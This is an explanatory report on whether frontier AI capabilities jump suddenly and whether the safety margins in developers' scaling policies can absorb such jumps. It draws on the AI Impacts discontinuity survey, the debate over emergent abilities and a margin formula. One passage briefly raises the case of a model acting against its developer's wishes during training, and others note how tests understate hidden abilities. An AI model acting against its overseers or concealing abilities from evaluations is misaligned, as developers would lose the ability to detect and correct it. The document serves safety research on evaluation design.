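# Sudden jumps in frontier AI capability: the measured record and what it means for safety margins

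## What counts as a jump, and what a safety margin must absorb

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules about when a model needs stronger protection. Under a typical rule, the company tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and must add safeguards once the results reach a stated level. Many of these rules set that level somewhat below the point where the company expects serious harm, leaving a margin so that the warning comes before the danger. If capability jumps, whether the warning still comes early enough depends on how much a model can improve between tests, how long safeguards take to build, and how large the margin is.

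In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, developers agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without mitigation. Companies still word these thresholds quite differently, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm a model would add, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

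Safety margins are much older than AI. Toxicologists take the highest dose at which an experiment showed no harmful effect and divide it by a safety factor, often 100, which combines a factor of ten for differences between animals and people with another ten for differences among people. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) describes the original choice of factors as "rather arbitrary", though later data gave it some support. It also reports the criticism that the method ignores the shape of the dose-response curve. Where harm rises steeply with dose, a small overshoot does much more damage than the size of the factor would suggest.

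### Terms and measures

A red line is a level of capability that a developer's or government's rule forbids any model to pass without stated safeguards. The safety margin is the gap between the level at which a rule requires action and the level at which its authors expect harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) created this margin by keeping the red line at the level that worried the company and setting the tests to trigger slightly below it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead lower the red line to roughly the point of "substantial" risk, leaving some distance before "severe" risk.

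Identifying a jump requires a way to measure capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, defines a model's time horizon as the time humans need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

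Developers have also measured progress by what goes into a model, using effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, using it doubles a training run's effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy tracked effective compute through the model's error in predicting text held back for testing.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Elicitation is what testers do to try to get a model's best performance, for instance by writing better instructions or adding scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps.

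### Four patterns that look alike on a chart

A sudden rise on a chart of AI progress can come from a level shift, a slope change, the scoring scale or the timing of releases. The table shows an invented example of each. In the "steady trend" column, ability rises by one point a month, and the last two columns are based on the same progress.

| Month | Steady trend | Level shift | Slope change | Benchmark score under the steady trend | Best released model under the steady trend |
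| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 0% | 100 |
| 2 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 0% | 100 |
| 3 | 103 | 103 | 103 | 2% | 100 |
| 4 | 104 | 110 | 106 | 12% | 100 |
| 5 | 105 | 111 | 109 | 50% | 100 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 112 | 88% | 106 |
| 7 | 107 | 113 | 115 | 98% | 106 |
| 8 | 108 | 114 | 118 | 100% | 106 |

A level shift is a one-time jump, after which progress continues from the higher level at the old pace. For example, if a trend rising one point a month predicts a score of 104 in month 4 and the model scores 110, the extra six points arrived six months early. A discontinuity is progress far above what the past trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures discontinuities by how many years early the progress came.

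A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a step. In the table, the rate goes from one point a month to three. The first reading after the change is only two points above the old trend, but by month 8 the excess is ten points and still growing. In month 6, both columns are at 112. An analyst with readings from only months 3 and 6 would see the same nine-point rise in each column and could not tell whether the rise was over or had just begun.

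With enough readings, statisticians can pull the two apart by segmented regression. The version in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* is

Y = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × D + β3 × (t − T) × D + error

where t is time, T is the date of the break, and D is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The coefficient β1 is the old slope, β2 the change in level and β3 the change in slope. With the break at month 4, the level-shift column gives β2 = 6 and β3 = 0. The slope-change column gives β2 = 0 and β3 = 2 if the break falls at month 3. Move the break to month 4 and the same readings give β2 = 2 and β3 = 2, a step and a faster trend together. In a study of, say, a new hospital policy, the researchers know the date on which the policy began. For AI progress the analyst often has to choose the trend break, the date at which the change becomes visible, from the same handful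 of points that the regression then has to explain.

The jump in the benchmark column is an artefact of the scoring scale. Ability rises by one point every month, but the score stays near zero for months, rises from 12% to 88% in two months, and then flattens out. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve like this to each benchmark in its index. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. Near 0% or 100%, a wide range of abilities produces almost the same score. The time horizon has a similar ceiling. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

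Such artefacts still matter, because harm can also rise steeply with skill. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each phase. With ten phases, an AI model that gets through each one 80% of the time completes the attack in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per phase, it completes about 60%. A jump in the score on an end-to-end attack test may therefore exaggerate the gain in underlying skill and still fairly reflect the increase in danger.

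The last column shows a lump caused by infrequent releases. The developer's models improve steadily, but the public sees a new one only every six months, and each appears to gain six points at once. Dividing the rise by the time since the last release gives the true rate of one point a month. Some lumpiness comes from training itself, since developers train models in discrete sizes, as Anthropic's 2023 policy noted. Sparse measurement adds more. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model and skips some releases, so two modest steps in capability can show up in its record as one large one.

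There is a longer-running dispute about whether "discontinuous" has a fixed meaning. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of world economic output over 10,000 years. Output fits a single accelerating curve, which makes it continuous, but on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks like an explosion. The dispute matters less for safety margins, because the relevant time scale is the weeks or months a developer takes to test and respond. If capability rises too fast for the developer to respond within that time, the margin fails, whatever curve the rise fits in retrospect.

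### The condition for a margin to hold

Suppose a model scores just under the level that triggers action, so that nobody acts. Its true ability may already be higher than its score, by an amount E. Before the next test result arrives, ordinary progress raises ability further, and it goes on doing so while engineers build the safeguards. A jump may come on top. The margin is wide enough if all of this still leaves ability at or below the danger level when the safeguards are ready:

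M ≥ r × (T_test + T_respond) + J + E

Here M is the safety margin and r is the trend rate of progress. T_test is the time between tests, including the wait for a result, and T_respond is the time needed to put safeguards in place. J is the largest rise above trend during those two periods, and E is the amount by which tests understate ability. All the capability quantities must be on the same scale. A developer that states its margin as a multiple of effective compute, as Anthropic did in 2023 with a sixfold buffer, can take logarithms, which turn multiples into sums.

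*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) presents a condition closely related to this one, comparing the time between consequential capability changes with the time needed to assess and respond to them. It cautions that changes coming faster than responses do not by themselves prove that safeguards are inadequate, because the size of each change and the existing margins also matter.

In a hypothetical example, the safety margin is 20 points on an invented scale, capability rises by one point a month, tests run every three months, and a response takes five months. The largest jump is six points, and tests understate ability by four.

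| Case | Trend term | J | E | Total | Margin of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 1 × (3 + 5) = 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | Holds, with 2 to spare |
| r doubles | 2 × (3 + 5) = 16 | 6 | 4 | 26 | Fails by 6 |
| J doubles | 1 × (3 + 5) = 8 | 12 | 4 | 24 | Fails by 4 |
| r doubles, safeguards ready in advance | 2 × (3 + 0) = 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | Holds |
| J doubles, safeguards ready in advance | 1 × (3 + 0) = 3 | 12 | 4 | 19 | Holds |

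In these examples, testing more often does not fix a failing margin. When r doubles, J and E take up ten points and leave ten for the trend. That is five months of progress at the new rate, and responding takes five months, so the wait between tests would have to be zero. When J doubles, only four months are left, which is less than the response time, so no testing schedule is frequent enough. Building the safeguards before the alarm makes the margin sufficient in both cases.

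A pause can have much the same effect. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in 2024, provided for putting deployment or development on hold if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready. A hold removes the trend term for the length of the response, but only for the company that pauses. It also comes too late if the model has already jumped past the danger level when the test result arrives. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would in that case lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and consider deleting them.

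The four patterns affect the sum differently, so it matters which one has occurred. A level shift uses up J once. A slope change raises r, which makes growth in every later window more likely to exceed the margin, even if the chart never shows a leap. A lump from infrequent releases is already included in r × T_test, provided T_test is the actual gap between tested models, so adding it as J would count it twice. An artefact of the scoring scale belongs in none of the terms if the scale measures ability, but it can distort estimates of r or J based on raw scores.

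Recent values of r have been high. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons rose about sixfold over the nine months to January 2026. At that pace, they would grow almost fivefold during the example's eight months of testing and response, before any jump is counted.

The condition is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the jump, the worst understatement and the longest wait all coincide. A margin that fails it may well hold in practice. How much the pessimism matters depends on the kind of harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) observes that when the risk is misuse by people, a developer can still catch a sudden dangerous ability by testing thoroughly after training and then withhold the model, provided nobody steals it. If the model itself might act against its developer's wishes, training and internal use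 could already be dangerous, and a test after training may come too late.

Barnett and Thiergart also question whether the gap exists. Many warning tests check for precursor abilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. If the dangerous ability follows the precursor sooner than expected, it can arrive before the next scheduled test. If a common cause produces both at once, there is no warning period. M in the condition was then always smaller than the people who wrote the rule believed.

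E is hard to bound because a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a class of software flaw, in the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it had several, so E had included nearly all of its ability on that task. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also hide ability, as Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy. E can also grow after a test is over. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who rely on a model's inability to do harm need a large margin, because later advances in scaffolding may make a released model dangerous.

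J is even harder to estimate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests on today's models cannot predict a breakthrough, and even a modest improvement in elicitation could raise the precursor and the dangerous ability together. A developer estimating J has little to go on except the record of past jumps, and a future jump could be larger than any so far.

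## Sudden jumps in older technologies: the AI Impacts survey

The longest record of sudden jumps comes from outside AI. In 2015 AI Impacts, a research project on how advanced AI might develop, began collecting cases of technologies that had improved abruptly. Researchers disagreed about whether AI would reach human-level ability gradually or in a sudden jump. AI Impacts wanted to find out how often other technologies had jumped and what, if anything, made a jump more likely. The frequency would serve as a starting estimate for AI, to be adjusted for any ways in which AI differs.

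AI Impacts initially knew of only two good examples of sudden jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and offered the public $50 to $500 for each new one. Readers, friends and image searches for steep graphs eventually brought in about ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. At the end of 2019, the researchers had not finished with around fifty of them.

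### Measuring a jump in years

For each suggestion, the researchers first chose a metric. Progress in cotton gins, for instance, could mean more cotton cleaned per worker per day or a lower cost to clean a dollar's worth of cotton. They often chose whichever metric had usable historical data.

They then estimated the past rate of progress separately for each data point, using only earlier points. A researcher judged whether the trend so far looked linear or exponential, picked the stretch of history that seemed relevant, and took the average rate between its first and last points. When progress sped up, the researchers treated the faster pace as a new trend only after two surprising points in a row.

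The last step converts the surprise into years:

years early = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. A new device reaches 800 units. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five have passed, so the device is 95 years early. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units.

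Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a century's worth of progress that arrives at once after a century's standstill scores zero.

AI Impacts counted an advance as a discontinuity if it came more than ten years sooner than expected from the earlier trend, and as a large one if it came at least a hundred years sooner. It called a discontinuity robust if a researcher also judged that trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

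### What the survey found

The survey covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the trends, since one event can set a record on several metrics. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten events.

| Event | Metric | Years early |
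| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
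| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

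A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it caused a sudden jump. Penicillin produced no ten-year jump in American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, and two obscure earlier gins look like bigger jumps, although the data for them are poor.

On average, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, but those points accounted for 14% of total progress. Grace concluded that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)".

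### Four of the ten cases

Explosives improved very slowly before 1945. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, that rating rose from about 0.5 to about 2, or two doublings. The atomic bomb Fat Man had a rating of around 4,500, about eleven doublings more, which would have taken some 5,500 years at the earlier rate. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years. A linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

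Physics explains most of this. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that even the weakest nuclear fuels hold more than a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the most energetic chemical fuels, with nothing in between. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so Grace argues that nobody could have started with a weak nuclear bomb and improved it. One reader objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only ten tons of TNT. That weakens the argument about total power, but the weapon was also small, so its energy per weight was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons.

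The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace guesses that physics made the jump large and wartime spending made it happen sooner.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, by John Alcock and Arthur Brown in 1919, averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts puts it 351 years ahead of the trend set by steamships. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had affected the Atlantic record because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The Wright brothers' first machine could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years early. The jump in 1919 was so large because it included sixteen years of gains in speed.

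The R-7, the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, passed a similar threshold in 1957. The previous record in the data was an airliner's 288 knots, and the missile travelled at roughly 10,000. Its exact speed is uncertain, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* shows that this hardly affects the finding of a large jump. To be less than a century ahead of the earlier trend, the missile would have had to travel horizontally at under 2,314 knots, which is too slow to cross the ocean. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs great speed to go far.

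Grace adds that someone watching rockets could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and simple mechanics gave the speed at which a rocket would cross an ocean. Past record speeds for Atlantic crossings did not indicate that a jump was coming.

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. After their discovery in 1911, the highest such temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year, and by the 1980s accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 K, and the next year a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K. The formula gives a jump of (93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1, or about 140 years. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record then rose by 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times the old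 rate.

### Jumps that start a faster trend

That last pattern is common in the survey. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Explosives are an extreme case. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) notes that the best explosive in 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for its weight, and that by 1960 the best was 5 million times as powerful. A likely reason for the pattern is that first versions leave so much room for improvement. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) finds that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, and that the technology then improves very quickly.

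Grace describes the link between jumps and faster growth as a quick observation that needs checking. If the link holds, a developer that has just seen a jump should also plan for faster progress.

The Great Eastern and the great pyramids are clear exceptions. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Height and tonnage depend heavily on what somebody will pay for, and a single patron or engineer can push them far ahead of demand. The nuclear and superconductor jumps, by contrast, opened up new physics that other people could keep exploiting.

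### AlexNet and computer chess

Two of the surveyed areas were in AI, and neither contained a ten-year discontinuity. One was image recognition, where many people remember AlexNet as the start of modern deep learning. AlexNet was the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every entrant in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that it came three years ahead of the previous trend when progress is measured by the raw error rate, four years by the logarithm of the error rate, and six years by its reciprocal.

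Those numbers are weak because the contest had run only twice before. Many different curves can pass through two points, and the data don't show which of the three versions of the error rate should rise in a straight line. A rate of past progress calculated from a single interval could easily be off by a factor of two. The result rules out very little, except perhaps a jump as large as the one nuclear weapons produced.

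Chess has a much better baseline because a Swedish association rated the leading programs from 1984 onwards. In 34 years of ratings, AI Impacts found no jump that put programs ten years ahead of trend. The most visible departure from the trend came around 2007. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts it at a bit over five years, while Grace later described a point in 2008 as four years ahead.

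### How far to trust the counts

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps and paid people for tips. Its finding that 32% of trends had a large, robust discontinuity is therefore weak evidence of how common such jumps are in technology generally, and the project itself calls its figures a loose upper bound. Patchy data may also have led it to miss some jumps, since any outside the years covered would go uncounted.

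The larger totals contain a lot of noise. One of the 39 large discontinuities, at 1,465 years, is Columbus's second voyage, which was much quicker than his first. AI Impacts attributes the difference to chance, experience and Columbus knowing where to go the second time. The robustness check removes cases like this but relies on one person's judgment. Grace would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

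The choice of curve matters at least as much. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's largest warships, used here as a proxy for ships generally, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. Compared with that curve, the Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years early, and all the discontinuities in warship size disappear.

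The ship was still remarkable. The hyperbola implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, so no ship built at that time could have been much more than 11 or 13 years ahead of it. The curve also failed soon afterwards, when ships stopped growing for decades. A curve that fits past data so closely that a jump no longer counts as one may be useless for predicting the next jump.

The yardstick can also miss enormous changes in pace. When jet-powered cars arrived, the land speed record went from gaining 1.8 miles an hour each year to gaining 164. Against a straight line through all earlier records, no single car was ten years early, because each beat the last by a modest amount and the records came in quick succession. In the terms used for AI trends, this was a slope change of about ninetyfold, and the main method recorded no discontinuity. (When AI Impacts split the records into several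 shorter trends, it found four, the largest of 25 years.)

AI Impacts also excluded cases in which a metric first rises from zero, because its method needs a past rate for comparison. By its definition, the first scooter was infinitely many years early in "number of scooters", which is a trivial result. AI Impacts argues that if a new thing is important, some broader metric will usually show the change. That argument is reasonable for transport or energy, but weaker for dangerous AI abilities, because the first model able to do something harmful may be the event that a rule has to catch.

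### A second count, and the argument about metrics

Nuño Sempere, who had also investigated ship sizes, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. Sempere read briefly about each and judged that progress had jumped in 19, maybe jumped in 13 and probably not jumped in 18. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

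To compare this with the AI Impacts figure, Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would prove large and robust if thoroughly investigated. That leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up, compared with AI Impacts' 32%. Excluding printing, the jumps came on average 88 years after 1750 or after work on the technology began, whichever was later. From this, Sempere estimated that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so each year, so a technology chosen at random has about a 0.1% chance.

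AI Impacts' trends also averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sempere's figure depends on the guess of a third and AI Impacts' average includes long stretches of ancient history with few data. The guess has a little support from an AI Impacts researcher, who replied that the project had measured eight of Sempere's technologies and confirmed big jumps in three. Sempere had marked nearly all eight as plausible big jumps.

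Even a sound base rate would be only part of the answer, because a jump at some point in a field's long history is much more likely than one at the particular point where its products become dangerous.

Some critics reject the whole exercise because, they say, a historian with enough metrics to choose from can always find one that moved smoothly, so "continuous" excludes nothing. Their favourite example is nuclear weapons, which were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per weight but no advance on cost. AI Impacts estimates that an extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, against roughly $10,500 for TNT itself in 1920, both in 2014 dollars. The critics answer that the bomb changed the world because it was possible, whatever it cost in 1946. They care about whether people have time to respond, which is also what matters for safety margins. The Aztecs,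 for example, encountered European ships suddenly, even though those ships may have grown steadily for centuries.

On the other hand, AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the metrics people care about most, because many people are already searching for every small improvement. The survey loosely fits this. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics.

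A safety rule, though, must use a metric that tracks the harm. Somebody defending a city in 1945 needed to know what one aircraft could carry, and a smooth trend in cost per ton would have falsely reassured them. The argument about effort may even count against AI developers here. They work hardest on general usefulness, so that may well improve smoothly, but few of them are trying to make a model better at helping with biological weapons. That ability would be a by-product, so it may jump suddenly, as ship size did.

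### Ten years is a long time

The survey's threshold for a moderate discontinuity, ten years of progress in one jump, suits technologies that take decades to change, but in AI only an almost absurd jump would reach it. METR estimates that time horizons rose sixfold in nine months. If that pace held for ten years, they would rise more than 20-billion-fold, so a model would have to jump from one-hour tasks to tasks of over two million years to meet the threshold. Even an enormous increase in spending could fall short. During the debate over Sempere's figures, one participant calculated that a secret trillion-dollar AI project, ten thousand times as expensive as the largest then known, would put training computation slightly less than four years ahead of its trend.

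Rules for frontier models need to account for jumps much smaller than the survey's ten-year threshold. A developer whose safety margin equals twenty months of ordinary progress could lose all of it to a model that arrived two years early. The survey lists both image recognition and chess as showing no discontinuity, although AlexNet was at least three years early and the chess jump about four or five. The threshold would also be too coarse for reasoning models, whose jumps need to be measured in months.

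## Abilities that appeared with scale, 2020 to 2023

From 2020 to 2023, developers improved language models largely by scaling them up, which meant using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and more training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model's average error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as training computation grew, so developers could forecast it. Scores on particular tasks were harder to forecast because some stayed near zero until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities arrived that way, tests on a smaller model would give no warning.

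### Addition in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested eight versions of the model on arithmetic. Each version read 50 solved sums in its prompt and then answered 2,000 new ones. Only exactly correct answers counted.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.7 billion | 12% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 56% | 8% |
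| 175 billion | 100% | 80% |

The largest model had not simply memorised the answers. OpenAI found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and the model's mistakes often came from failing to carry a one.

On a chart, scores on three-digit addition jump at the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI tested no sizes in between, so that step covers a thirteenfold increase in model size, while the one before it covers only a doubling. The score rose about ninefold in each step, so the proportional gain relative to model growth was much faster before the apparent jump than during it.

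Scores also depended heavily on the prompt. The largest model got 34% of three-digit additions right with no solved examples and 66% with one. A tester who gave no examples would have missed about half of the ability.

### The claim of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many such cases and defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

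*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) includes MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, among its examples of emergence. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. An appendix to the paper lists 137 emergent abilities, by the count in *Emergence* (2025).

The Word in Context test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is another example of how easily people can misread a score at chance. GPT-3 did no better than guessing in the main version of the test. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same one-directional design, with roughly eight times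 as much computation as GPT-3, and it scored above chance.

The scale at which an ability appeared varied between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons, and warned against treating the threshold for any ability as fixed.

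*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested three later models of seven to nine billion parameters on its own set of simple additions, and they got between 98.5% and 100% right. GPT-3 at 6.7 billion parameters had got 12% of two-digit sums right. A safety rule that applied only above a fixed number of parameters, or a fixed amount of raw computation, would therefore miss increasingly capable models over time. Effective compute is meant to correct for this.

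### The mirage argument

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the sharp rises came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. They write in the abstract that the alleged abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics".

A short calculation shows how scoring can create a jump. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer has n tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of one another. The whole answer is right only if every token is, so the probabilities multiply:

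chance that the whole answer is right = p × p × … × p = p^n

The number of wrong tokens to expect is n × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a ten-token answer, the two measures look like this:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Wrong tokens expected in 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 81.7% |

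Raising p from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 32 percentage points to the score, while the smaller increase from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 47. The slope of the curve is n × p^(n−1), so one more percentage point of accuracy per token adds about 0.4 points to the score for whole answers at p = 0.70 and about eight at p = 0.98.

Schaeffer's team therefore recommended measures that give partial credit. One is token edit distance, which counts the token changes, insertions and deletions needed to correct an answer. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) summarises the finding that improvement tends to look smooth and predictable on this measure but sharp when scored by accuracy.

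Larger tests help because small ones usually miss rare successes. If a model has a probability of p = 0.5 of getting each token right, it gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a 100-question test it would most likely score zero, and the ability would look absent. On a 10,000-question test it would get about ten right, and researchers could track the improvement from there.

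The formula does not cover multiple-choice tests, where the answer can be a single letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more general version of the effect, in which a test turns a continuous score into a pass or a fail at some threshold. If a model's confidence in the right option rises slowly from 20% to 30% while its confidence in the best wrong option stays at 25%, its answer changes from wrong to right when the rising confidence passes 25%. When the answers to many questions change at around the same model size, accuracy jumps.

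### Do sharp rises survive smoother scoring?

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tested it on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. They measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, even if its final answer is wrong. On all six tasks, the loss improved among small models whose scores were stuck near chance, so these models were getting better in a way the scores did not show, much as Schaeffer's team later argued.

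Two of their other results are harder to explain as a mirage. On three tasks that require a written answer, the sharp rise remained under every measure that BIG-Bench provided, including several that give credit for partly correct text. On three multiple-choice tasks, the loss at first fell for right and wrong options alike. The two separated only beyond a certain scale, and accuracy then rose. So the loss could fall smoothly while a small model still could not distinguish the correct option from the wrong ones.

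Wei and colleagues also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which a task score would rise sharply, though it did show that something was improving. It is much easier to find a smooth curve afterward than to know beforehand which one matters and where on it a task becomes feasible.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used continuous measures and still found abrupt changes. Several measures shifted together, including word length, vocabulary and a standard statistic for the distance between two probability distributions. None of these measures has a scoring threshold, so a threshold cannot explain the shift. The result supports the idea that networks sometimes reorganise suddenly, but the models were small and the measures describe only their text, so it provides little evidence about whether a large model could suddenly become dangerous.

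The dispute has narrowed since 2023, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness contested. The scoring effect is simple mathematics and certainly accounts for some of the jumps, but not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* reasonably asks that a claim of emergence hold up under a change of metric, a change of prompt and a separate look at easy and hard questions. GPT-3's addition scores would probably fail the first two tests.

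### When the whole task is what matters

Even where the mirage argument is right, it provides limited reassurance for someone writing a safety rule, because harm often depends on complete success, as in the ten-phase cyberattack. In those cases, the steep curve is the one that tracks the danger.

Success on longer tasks also jumps, but later. If a model completes each step with probability p = 0.98, it completes 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of hundred-step tasks. If p then rises to 0.995, success on the hundred-step tasks rises to 61%. A developer watching only the short tasks would see a modest gain, from 82% to 95%, and might conclude that progress was slowing.

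The strict score can also understate the danger. A person working with the model may be able to repair the one bad step in ten, in which case partial credit is the better guide. Or an attacker may be able to check each result and try again. At p = 0.70, the model completes a ten-step task only 2.8% of the time, but 50 independent attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success.

The findings from Schaeffer's team are a practical reason to measure p, the share of steps a model gets right, as well as the final score. A developer who knows that p is 90% and has been rising steadily can estimate roughly when complete successes will become common. The weakest part of this forecast is its assumption that errors on different steps are independent. GPT-3's trouble with carrying suggests that its errors clustered around one difficult operation, and a model that masters such an operation could improve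 on many steps at once.

### Was GPT-4 a jump?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and training computation, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could not place it precisely on a scaling chart. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25. The central estimate is nearly 70 times the training computation of GPT-3 and about eight times that of PaLM. Even if capability improved smoothly with scale, an increase this large would look like a sudden jump.

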